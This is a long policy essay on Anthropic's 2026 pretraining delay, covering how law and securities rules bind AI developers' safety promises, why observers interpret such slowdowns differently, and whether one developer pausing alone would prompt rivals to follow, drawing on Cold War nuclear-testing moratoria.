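SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow its published compliance framework, but the company's remaining promises to delay are in the RSP. Anthropic could still get into trouble for lying about the RSP, because SB 53 also bans misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. But it has a reason not to move its promises to delay into the compliance framework, where breaking one could lead to a fine. Any company would have the same reason, so a law that enforces whatever developers write down may encourage them to make fewer written promises.

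Federal law could change all of this. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. It would also have replaced state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which critics said would override parts of SB 53. An Anthropic policy lead then said the company would revise the language on state law. Six weeks later Amodei proposed a much stronger system, with an agency that could block training and a federal law that mostly left states free to go further. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with Amodei about leaving states that freedom, and about not letting compliance with a new law protect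 a company from being sued for the harm it causes.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic also described the delay in the prospectus it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October. Mistakes in a prospectus can be expensive. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* places the disclosure in the risk factors section, which is about 94 pages long. According to Tech Trenches, the filing described a recent decision to delay pretraining for over a month to make the model's weights harder to steal.

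Radar Digital pointed out that Anthropic didn't say when the delay occurred, which model it affected or whether it changed the launch schedule. The filing is consistent with the delay from November to January that Amodei announced five weeks later, but it doesn't confirm those dates. An investor reading it in October couldn't have told whether the delay was nearly over or hadn't started.

Anthropic had a good legal reason to mention the delay. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares in a public offering sue the company if its registration statement contains a materially false statement or omits something needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Courts have also allowed lawsuits against companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened. Anthropic had just delayed its next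 model, so it would have risked such a lawsuit if it had written only that safety measures might someday slow it down.

That supports the claim that something was delayed, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic did not exaggerate the delay. Securities law mostly protects people who paid too much for their shares, and an investor who believed in an imaginary delay would have expected lower profits and offered less. Damages under Section 11 also depend on the shares losing value. Anthropic sold them at $83, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), and they closed at $106.45 on the day of Amodei's essay, so a buyer suing then would have had no loss to recover. The legal risk would be greater if Anthropic had claimed security improvements that it hadn't made and someone then stole the model.

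The SEC can act without showing that anyone lost money. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explained that SEC staff also review a prospectus before the sale and may ask a company to substantiate its claims. But this review is not an inspection of Anthropic's data centers. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual warning that no regulator has judged whether the document is accurate.

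Promises about the future get more legal protection than statements about the past. In general, a listed company isn't liable for a forward-looking statement if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that the company knew the statement was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection, so it didn't cover Anthropic's prospectus, although courts still take a prospectus's warnings into account. The protection may cover much of what Anthropic says now that it is listed. Someone suing over Amodei's November essay would also have to show intent or recklessness, under the general rule against securities fraud. Evidence could disprove a factual statement such as "We delayed pretraining", but "We'll extend the delay if we aren't satisfied" is nearly impossible to challenge unless someone finds a message showing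 that Anthropic had already decided not to extend it.

Investors can also compare what a company has told them at different times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would otherwise limit its pace only if the whole industry did. He also thought the company was understating its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A month later, Anthropic unilaterally announced the 14-day rule, a small measure but more than he had expected from the filing.

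### Could shareholders force it to restart?

The law gives directors a lot of discretion, even in an ordinary listed corporation, so they don't have to break a promise to pause whenever keeping it would reduce profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by what the company does and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that these duties may conflict with financial performance, EconoTimes reported.

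In Delaware, directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that some sensible person would approve. A six-week delay to improve security would easily meet this standard, but a two-year halt that bankrupted the company would be more debatable.

Directors can use the same freedom to decide against a pause. Only shareholders, not the public, can sue them for getting the balance wrong, and in a listed company those suing must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the closing price on 30 November, that would be about 19,000 shares. A group of worried investors could afford that many, but they would have to persuade a court that no sensible person would have kept training.

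Shareholders who want Anthropic to move faster or slower can't easily vote the directors out either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses a majority of the board, and a company controlled by Anthropic's seven founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to Anthropic. Mowshowitz added that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This arrangement protects a pause from impatient investors as long as the founders support it, but it also gives outsiders little power to start one.

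OpenAI made a somewhat firmer arrangement when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. It agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could stop a model's release, and that directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions. The committee is still part of OpenAI, but the attorneys general can try to enforce the agreement.

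### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, does not bind anyone in a comparable way. The Associated Press reported it under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but a company could adopt all three while training at full speed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

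The accord may still have had some influence. Amodei said it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and OpenAI presented its November agreements with Apollo and the others as a way of honoring it. Mowshowitz found that plausible, but because OpenAI cited the accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September, he feared that the company was replacing the pledge with the accord.

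If a company ignores the accord, the White House can complain but can't take the company to court. If the company claims to be following the accord and lies about what its auditor found, California's attorney general might have a case under SB 53, and the company's shareholders might have a case too.

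## Why do people read the same slowdown in opposite ways?

Outsiders can check so little about a pause that they mostly judge it by guessing why the company announced it. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining has at least five possible explanations. The company may have wanted better security and alignment, as Amodei said. It may have run into technical trouble and needed to account for a late model, or it may have been short of chips. It may also have wanted to look responsible to customers and recruits, or hoped for laws that would burden its rivals more than itself. Several of these can be true at once, and Amodei's essay would probably have looked much the same in each case.

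### How an announcement can lower trust

In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that a company mainly cares about safety, a 30% chance that it is in technical trouble and a 30% chance that it mainly wants publicity. The company then announces a delay for safety reasons. She thinks a safety-minded company would do this with probability 0.3, since it could often make its models safer without a delay, or delay without telling anyone. A company in trouble needs an excuse and a company that wants publicity needs an audience, so she puts the probability at 0.6 for each of those. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the company mainly cares about safety is now

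(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.12 / 0.48 = 25%

An announcement about safety has made her less confident that the company cares about it.

Another reader also starts at 40%, but he thinks that companies in trouble usually hide it and that publicity seekers would rather launch a product. He puts the probability of the announcement at 0.6 for a safety-minded company and 0.2 for the others, so his estimate rises to about 67%. Both readers calculate correctly, but they disagree about how often insincere companies announce delays, and there have been too few delays to show which of them is right.

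Suppose an auditor then confirms that the company has moved 100 engineers from making models more capable to securing them. Both readers think a safety-minded company would do this with probability 0.8, and a company with other motives with probability 0.2. Her estimate that the company is safety-minded rises from 25% to about 57%, and his from 67% to about 89%. They still disagree, but both now think safety is the most likely motive.

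The transfer would persuade her less if she thought technical trouble was also a plausible cause, since a failed training run may leave engineers with nothing to do. If she puts the chance of a transfer given technical trouble at 0.5 instead of 0.2, she ends up at only 43%.

### An option or a freeze?

Some people disagree about a company's motives because they have misread its statement. Anthropic wrote in its June essay that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Tastan Sevinc (2026) reported in *Anthropic calls for global coordination to pause frontier AI development*. Anthropic was asking for the option to pause, not for a pause itself, and said it expected to use that option only if its rivals verifiably did the same.

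Many headlines said Anthropic had called for a halt to AI development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) was milder in its opening, which said the company had "suggested" a global pause. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, also reported a call for a pause. Below its headline, Business Standard's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns of risks* (2026) said Anthropic wanted laboratories to "consider" a coordinated pause. In Argentina, El Destape's *Alerta máxima en Silicon Valley* (2026) reported a request to freeze development worldwide, then quoted the sentence about an option. Reuters' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) came closest to what Anthropic had said, since its full headline added "if risks rise".

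Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence objected that Anthropic had not called for a pause. They thought the essay was deliberately vague, so that worried employees and politicians would hear concern while investors would hear that work would continue. They pointed out that Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who helped write the essay, told CNN that the company would keep building its technology. His defenders replied that he also talked about slowing down later in the same answer.

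Wanting the option to pause is a clear position. Someone who expects AI to go well if developers take precautions will want them to be able to pause but not to pause now, while someone who expects AI to end in extinction will find that evasive. The essay described in some detail what a joint pause would require, but it was vague about what Anthropic itself would do. That vagueness made it easier for opposed audiences to approve of the essay, whether or not anyone planned this.

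### Too little, too much or a hoax

Amodei tried to prevent the same confusion in September by writing that pacing did not mean halting, but he only partly succeeded. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asked in its headline whether this was "a Safety Pause or a Strategic Retreat". *Skrita igra velikih* (2026), in the Slovenian lifestyle magazine Moški svet, correctly said that Amodei was proposing a controlled pace and not a complete stop, but by the end it discussed the motives behind his "wish for a halt". When Anthropic disclosed the pretraining delay in its prospectus in October, NDTV wrote that the company "halts AI training", although Anthropic had delayed only one stage of training for one model.

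Politicians mostly disagreed about whether the September proposal was enough. According to ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna wanted a ban on AI that improves itself and criminal penalties for companies whose systems break the law. Another Democrat, Ted Lieu, thanked Amodei for his leadership but asked him to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models. Both understood that the proposal was to pace AI development rather than halt it. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026).

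Readers can misjudge what a company said or why it said it. They can correct the first mistake by reading the company's statement, but judging its motive requires evidence about what the company does. Misreading the statement can also lead readers to misjudge the motive. Amodei's September essay did not promise a halt, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. Someone who believed he had promised one would take the release as proof that he was lying.

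### The charge of marketing

For years, people have suspected AI companies of calling their products dangerous as a form of advertising, since a model that is too dangerous to release sounds very capable. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* noted that critics have sometimes dismissed such warnings as attempts to sell the technology's capabilities and present the companies as its best stewards.

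Tech Trenches made the fullest version of this charge. It compared Anthropic's statements with the company's business calendar and found that every 2026 statement came close to a product launch or a financing event. The June essay appeared three days after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public, the September essay 10 days before the release of Opus 5.5, and the November essay 11 days after the shares began trading. Tech Trenches admitted that it could not prove the timing was deliberate.

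The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company has so many filings and launches that an essay could easily fall near one by chance. About 45% of the days between June and November are within 11 days of at least one of just five events that Tech Trenches lists: the confidential filing, the public filing, the stock market debut, and the product launches of 22 September and 9 November. Three essays published on random dates would all fall that close about 9% of the time. That figure would be higher if the calculation included more launches or accounted for the 11-day window being chosen to fit the essays.

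Moški svet described a more specific financial motive. If the law slows the development of new models, expensive hardware keeps its value for longer, and cheaper competitors can't undercut the leaders with comparable models. Companies about to sell shares would like both. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic fitted this explanation well in September. OpenAI was losing money, and Moški svet reported that it had used up $3.7 billion in cash in the first quarter, but Altman said it would not list its shares until 2027. Anthropic was about to list, but Mowshowitz found in its prospectus a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and $131 billion on hand.

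Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the companies also benefit from changing the subject. While people discuss extinction, they pay less attention to the military's use of AI, mass surveillance or the environmental impact of data centers. The warnings could have this effect even if every executive believes them.

Amodei answered some of these complaints in August, after the investor Gavin Baker said Amodei's warnings had helped turn Americans against AI, particularly data centers. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) that Amodei said he discussed benefits and risks about equally, and blamed the backlash on "a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry. He thought the fairest criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, "instead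 of all this stuff about messaging and marketing".

Baker's complaint is some evidence against the charge that the warnings are marketing. If warnings make towns refuse data centers, they hurt AI companies' business. They could still work as marketing if they impressed business customers more than they annoyed anyone else. Anthropic's spokesperson also told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, which is harder to explain as promotion for a stock market listing in November 2026.

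### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets a regulator to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until 2026, has accused Anthropic of attempting it since at least October 2025, when he described a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's admiring *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects his remarks. He has called loss of control and widespread unemployment legitimate worries, but thinks Anthropic exaggerates them. In August 2026 he predicted that pre-release testing would become a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices where Americans wait in line for a driver's license.

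A fixed burden favors large companies. Suppose testing and outside evaluators cost every frontier developer $50 million a year. Anthropic reportedly had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the cost would be about 0.1% of its annual revenue. For a challenger with revenue of $200 million, it would be 25%. Tech Trenches made the same point about Amodei's proposed waiting period, which a newly listed company can withstand more easily than one still trying to reach the frontier. Moški svet recalled that American airlines lobbied for a strict regulator in the name of safety in 1938, and that the regulator kept out cheaper rivals for 40 years.

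Amodei replied in August that people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as restraining corporations and protecting ordinary people. Sacks answered that wealthy industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules those groups want. Both happen, so the details of what Anthropic has asked for matter more than what regulation usually does.

Those details don't fit Sacks's theory very well. Anthropic's draft bill would have let officials ask a court to block a model only in an extreme emergency, which would do little to keep out competitors. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, complained that it was too weak to justify overriding state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft as a translation of the company's existing proposals. He said Anthropic was still working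 out whether Amodei's newer ideas about pacing could be turned into law. The draft is better evidence that Anthropic wanted one light federal rule in place of several state ones, which would also be self-interested.

Anthropic's Mythos model has served as an argument for regulation even though the company held it back. Alberto (2026), in *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, called Mythos the company's most persuasive lobbying tool. The Trump administration had opposed restrictions on AI, but began considering a government review of new models after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. Alberto also observed that Anthropic kept showing off the model's test scores and planned to release it once OpenAI had better models on the market. That timing looks commercial, but a company that cared only about safety might have chosen it too, because withholding a dangerous tool does less good once people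 can get a similar one elsewhere.

### What the share price can't show

In September, The Business Times asked how investors "eager for margins and profits" would react to the idea of slowing down. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay came out. The rise does not by itself show that investors welcomed the delay, or that they thought it was fake.

Several other things could explain the rise. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, had said it would add Anthropic to its Global Standard indexes as of the close that day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Funds that copy an index have to buy the shares in it. Few Anthropic shares were available because the company had sold only about a 6% stake, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle For Nasdaq*.

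There is no standard amount to subtract for this, since joining an index doesn't guarantee that a company's share price will rise. SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day the company joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

The shares were also already recovering before the essay came out. They had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), then climbed 24% to $91.88. Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day* reported that they reached $123.20 three days after the essay. A 16% move in a day is less remarkable for a stock this volatile. Other AI shares were rising too, and one analyst had just estimated that Anthropic's annual revenue rate could approach $89 billion by December.

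So the essay might have lowered the price. For example, if index buying added 8 percentage points and the wider recovery added 11, then the essay took away 3. Nobody knows the real figures, and many other combinations add up to the same rise. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October. On 30 November investors learned its approximate dates, the 14-day rule and Amodei's proposals for a law.

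MarketBeat, which publishes automated stock reports, also interpreted the delay in two ways. Its morning report, *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026), listed the delay as neutral because better safeguards might support trust in the company. After the shares had risen further, *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* listed it as negative because it could postpone progress in a fast-moving market.

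Prices in the minutes before and after the essay appeared, compared with those of other AI companies, would be better evidence of how investors reacted, but not of why. Investors with different views of the slowdown could all push the price up. One might buy because the delay seems too short to be a real sacrifice, another because a stolen model would be a disaster and the sacrifice seems worthwhile, and a third because they suspect regulatory capture and think a new law might hold back Anthropic's competitors.

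### Seeing what one expects

Political scientists have studied similar misunderstandings between governments. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis argued that people fit new information into what they already believe, often without noticing that it would fit other beliefs just as well. He didn't think this was always irrational, because nobody could make sense of an ambiguous message without a prior theory. The danger is that people then count the message as further proof of their theory.

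Readers can use Bayes' rule to catch this. The reader in the first example became more suspicious when the company announced a delay, so she has to become less suspicious if it doesn't. By her estimates, a safety-minded company stays silent with probability 0.7 and the others with probability 0.4. If no announcement comes, her belief that the company mainly cares about safety should therefore rise from 40% to about 54%. A critic who would call a delay publicity and the lack of one recklessness has stopped learning from what the company does, as has an admirer who would call a delay responsible and the lack of one a sign that everything is safe.

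Jervis also found that people tend to see other governments as more unified and calculating than they are, and to mistake coincidence or muddle for a plan. OpenAI published a statement about limits on superintelligence on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, and Tech Trenches thought the two sounded like "a chorus". The companies may have coordinated, but they were also responding to the same incidents and political debate. Tech Trenches also took the contrast between Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's essay as evidence that the company told the public one thing and congressional staff another. In Cimino's account, the lobbyists were working from older proposals than Amodei was, which is a less sinister explanation and at least as ordinary.

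The people sending a message make a matching mistake. According to Jervis, people who know their own intentions are good tend to assume that others can see this. Anthropic's staff know whether they are really working on security, so they may underestimate how much evidence outsiders need.

Officials also have to judge what a sacrifice means in an industry they may not know. CSET warned that officials may misinterpret signals if they lack the context to assess capabilities in different areas of technology, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A defense official used to 15-year weapons programs could dismiss a six-week delay as meaningless. A colleague who knows only that American developers are a few months apart might think the same delay decisive, not realizing how much other research continues during it. CSET recommended that officials practice with such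 signals in exercises before a crisis, and discuss their assumptions with allies and competitors.

### What the public believes

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies' calls for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. About 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, but 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

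CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) described a YouGov survey from the same week in which people tended to doubt that the companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. The Egyptian outlet El Balad reported in *استطلاع* ("Poll") on a Quinnipiac University poll that separated pausing from slowing down, which headlines had blurred together. In that poll, 30% wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until experts could assess its safety, while 47% wanted to slow it down.

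In the same poll, 77% wanted a pause or a slowdown and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 51% must have held both views. At least about half the public therefore wants something close to what Amodei and Altman say they want, but doesn't trust them. That may be why 86% favored making companies meet independent safety standards. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority backed this requirement.

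None of these figures measures whether people believe the companies' reasons for slowing down. Someone who generally distrusts an executive may still believe he is frightened of his own product. A better survey question would describe a particular delay and ask people to choose among explanations including safety, technical trouble and publicity.

### Telling the motives apart

An announcement alone can't separate motives that would all have produced it. Some of the surrounding facts could:

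| Question | Answer that would favor safety | Answer that would favor another motive |
|---|---|---|
| How were small trial runs going before the delay? | Well | Badly, which suggests technical trouble |
| What did the reserved chips do during the delay? | Alignment experiments, or nothing | Served customers, which suggests a shortage of chips |
| What ended the delay? | The company met a standard it had named beforehand | It fixed a training problem, or new chips arrived |
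| How did the company first disclose it? | Quietly, or only because it had to | With a publicity campaign |
| Which laws does the company support? | Ones that cost it as much as they cost its rivals | Ones that mainly burden newcomers |

No single answer would be conclusive. For example, a safety-minded company might also let customers use its spare chips rather than waste them. If the probability of doing so is 0.6 for a safety-minded company and 0.9 for a company short of chips, then learning that customers are using those chips should change a reader's mind only slightly.

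Anthropic first disclosed its delay among the risk factors in its prospectus. If it had delayed training for publicity, it would probably have announced the delay somewhere more prominent. But the placement doesn't explain why Amodei wrote an essay about the delay five weeks later, because a company can have one reason for delaying a model and another for talking about it. He could have wanted to protect the model from thieves in October and to influence Congress in November.

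The restart in January should provide more evidence. If pretraining begins the same week a large new cluster opens, a shortage of chips becomes a more likely explanation. If Anthropic extends the delay even though the chips are ready and the trial runs have gone well, while OpenAI trains at full speed, technical trouble and a shortage of chips become much less likely explanations.

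## What would others conclude if one developer stopped alone?

A developer could send a much stronger signal than any of the 2026 delays by halting all work on more capable models, or leaving the field, without waiting for its rivals. No leading developer has done either, so claims about what would follow are conjecture. The best evidence comes from smaller refusals by AI companies and from the history of arms control.

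Some critics think nothing short of stopping would be enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 when he saw the 14-day waiting period. His own advice was to stop the car. But several companies are developing AI, and if any one of them could cause a catastrophe for everyone, a company that stops alone has to hope that the others slow down or stop too.

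### The case for going first

The fullest picture of a lone pause comes from a fictional news story, *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, which appeared on LessWrong in April 2026. In the story, Anthropic stops training new models but keeps selling its existing ones. Analysts guess that the company has lost $150 billion to $250 billion in value. Within days, five governments call for emergency talks, and a bill to halt data center construction gains supporters in Congress. The author wrote it to challenge the idea that a lone pause would achieve nothing because worse companies would carry on.

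The argument is that a company that may have given up half its value would have to be believed, because that would be a very strange way to seek publicity. Its rivals would then have to explain to their own employees and customers why they could safely build what it could not. People who favored a lone pause in that year's debates on LessWrong also recalled Altman and Hassabis saying that they might stop if others did. Finally, governments would take the danger more seriously, as the Trump administration did after Anthropic withheld Mythos.

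Anthropic has already made one expensive refusal, and some people still doubted its motives. In early 2026 it refused to drop two contract restrictions that barred the US Department of Defense from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The government told its agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic said this would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) nevertheless treats the restrictions as part of the company's brand. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on its classified networks.

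Refusing to change a contract is much less drastic than halting AI development, yet the department soon had other suppliers. A company that stopped developing AI would leave its rivals an even bigger opening.

The rivals' past remarks wouldn't bind them either. Suppose five leading developers have each said they would stop if all the others did. If one stops, each of the remaining four still has three competitors at work, so it can truthfully say its condition hasn't been met.

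Governments might also respond by helping the companies still racing. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

### Sincere but mistaken

A sacrifice could prove that a developer believed its models were dangerous without proving that the belief was correct. Observers could conclude that the company had panicked, or that its own model was unusually bad and its rivals' models were fine. If it had recently fallen behind, they might think it was giving up and calling this caution. Politicians might see only arrogance or hype. One LessWrong commenter thought most politicians would have seen the withholding of Mythos that way if they had had no other evidence.

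Suppose five developers estimate the chance that their next models will escape human control, and get 5%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 30%. If each would stop at 25%, only the last one stops. Its estimate is more than twice the average of 13%, so the other four can reasonably suspect that it made a mistake. They should also wonder whether it has seen something they haven't, but they can't tell unless it shows them its evidence.

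One reader of the fictional story objected that the pause had failed, because reporters in the story were still asking why Anthropic had paused. The reader compared this to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" but gave no details. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Another reader, Thomas Kwa, said Anthropic would look irrational if it paused now without giving evidence. The story's author defended the idea that a lone pause would have large effects, but conceded that the governments in the story had reacted too quickly and that too many things had gone well at once.

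Publishing evidence of how a model became dangerous might help someone else build another. A developer could instead show the evidence privately to rivals and government testers. Another commenter suggested a channel where chief executives could each say in secret that they were worried enough to discuss a pause. The system would connect them only if at least two had said so, so nobody would have to go first in public.

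### Who would be in front?

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* argues that one laboratory could pause immediately but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause. A lone pause would change which developer leads without starting the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing. If it let the least cautious developers catch up, everyone could be less safe.

This objection is serious if the next company in line is more reckless, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep going. Felstead pointed out that each laboratory may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should continue, though they can't all be right. Amodei conceded in a footnote that a company can still pull others toward safer practices when it isn't the leader, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz took this as a reason for Anthropic to be content with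 second place. But dropping to second place requires only slowing down, and a company that stopped altogether would fall further behind every month.

The objection also doesn't settle the matter, because a lone pause can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the careful developer stays in front, 22% if it stops and nobody follows, and 10% if its example makes everyone stop for long enough. If others follow with probability p, stopping makes the risk

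22 − 12p percent

which is below 20% once p is above one-sixth, or about 17%. If losing the careful developer would raise the risk to 30% instead of 22%, p would have to be above 50%. People who disagree about a lone pause may therefore agree about how likely rivals are to follow, but disagree about how much difference it makes which company leads.

Opponents also argue that a developer can stop alone only once, because if nobody follows, it won't have a lead to give up next time. Suppose the chance that others follow is 20% today but will be 50% in a year, when more of their researchers are worried. If the developer stops now, the risk is 19.6%. If another year of racing adds 1 percentage point to the risk, stopping next year makes it 17%, so the developer should wait. If the year adds 4 points, stopping next year makes it 20%, so waiting would be a mistake. But a developer that never wants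 to stop can also say every year that next year would be better.

### Nineteen months without a Soviet test

During the nuclear arms race, one government stopped testing alone. At the end of July 1985, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that his country would suspend nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the halt would last until 1 January and would continue after that if the United States also stopped testing.

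The Reagan administration dismissed this as propaganda. The Soviet Union had already carried out ten tests that year, so it could easily take a break. Time called the freeze "rather self-serving". People were similarly suspicious of Anthropic's pretraining delay and wondered whether the company had just finished training other models.

On 5 December Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that American inspectors would be welcome if the United States joined the testing halt. According to Time, the administration suddenly began to listen, because the Soviets had refused for 25 years to let foreigners inspect their most sensitive military sites. The White House answered in a statement of 19 December (Reagan Library, 1985) that any limits on testing would require better verification. It pointed to Reagan's invitation to Soviet experts to measure an American test with any instruments they liked.

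Verification wasn't the only obstacle. In March 1986 Gorbachev promised not to test again until the United States did. The White House replied that nuclear weapons remained an important part of American deterrence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won’t Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn’t*. An administration that wants to test its own weapons won't stop just because it believes the other side has. The United States tested again that same month, but the Soviet Union continued its pause.

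That July, American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. They worked with a private group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Instruments close to the site can detect explosions too small for distant stations to tell apart from earthquakes. The visit made it harder to argue that the Soviets would never let foreigners check, but it did not win over the administration. In August, Matlock still wrote that if the Soviets wanted to end testing, they would work with the United States on verification (*Note From Jack Matlock of the National Security Council Staff*, 1986).

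On 18 August Gorbachev extended the halt to the end of the year. American government analysts at FBIS (1986), which monitored foreign broadcasts, thought his speech was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in the West. They also noted that he had worked hard to justify the halt to his own public, and suspected that he was under pressure to resume testing. He could have been courting foreign opinion while also hurting himself politically at home.

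In December 1986 the Soviet government said it would end its moratorium after the first American test of the new year, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The United States tested on 3 February 1987 and the Soviet Union on 26 February, nearly 19 months after the moratorium began.

The moratorium failed to stop American testing. It may have done more for verification. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 they ratified treaties limiting the size of tests, though relations had improved for many other reasons by then. Gorbachev announced another unilateral halt in October 1991, and a year later Congress imposed one on the United States. His offer was much the same as in 1985, but the Cold War was over. This gives some support to the view that whether others follow a lone pause depends on its timing.

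### Small steps that invite an answer

In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more cautious way to go first, which he called GRIT, for "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction". A country announces a small concession in advance and carries it out on schedule, whatever the other side says. It makes the concession easy to check and invites a comparable step in return, without insisting on a particular one. If the other side responds, the country does a little more. If the other side takes advantage, the country retaliates just enough to undo the gain. It never gives up so much at once that being cheated would be a disaster.

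The best-known example came in June 1963, when President Kennedy said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others didn't. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, praised the speech and said he would stop building strategic bombers. Less than two months later the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni regarded this as a trial of ideas like Osgood's. It was an imperfect trial, because the Cuban missile crisis had just frightened both sides and both had recently finished large series of tests.

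In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw many of its short-range nuclear weapons, without waiting for a treaty. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Laboratory studies by the psychologist Svenn Lindskold and others tended to find that people cooperate more with a partner who announces cooperative moves and then makes them, but the players in such games have little to lose.

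Gorbachev's 1985 testing moratorium followed some of Osgood's advice, but he asked for one large concession in return, an end to American testing. Amodei came closer to Osgood's method in September 2026, when he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else and called on governments to make its rivals follow. The same day, Altman promised to match him, though Mowshowitz thinks neither company has fully delivered. A rival could answer Anthropic's 14-day waiting period with one of its own, or with something else of similar value.

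### Why a company is not a superpower

Gorbachev risked much less of his country's position by halting nuclear tests for 19 months than an AI company would risk of its own by stopping for as long. The Soviet Union still had thousands of working warheads, but the company's models would be several generations old by the end, and its customers would probably have left.

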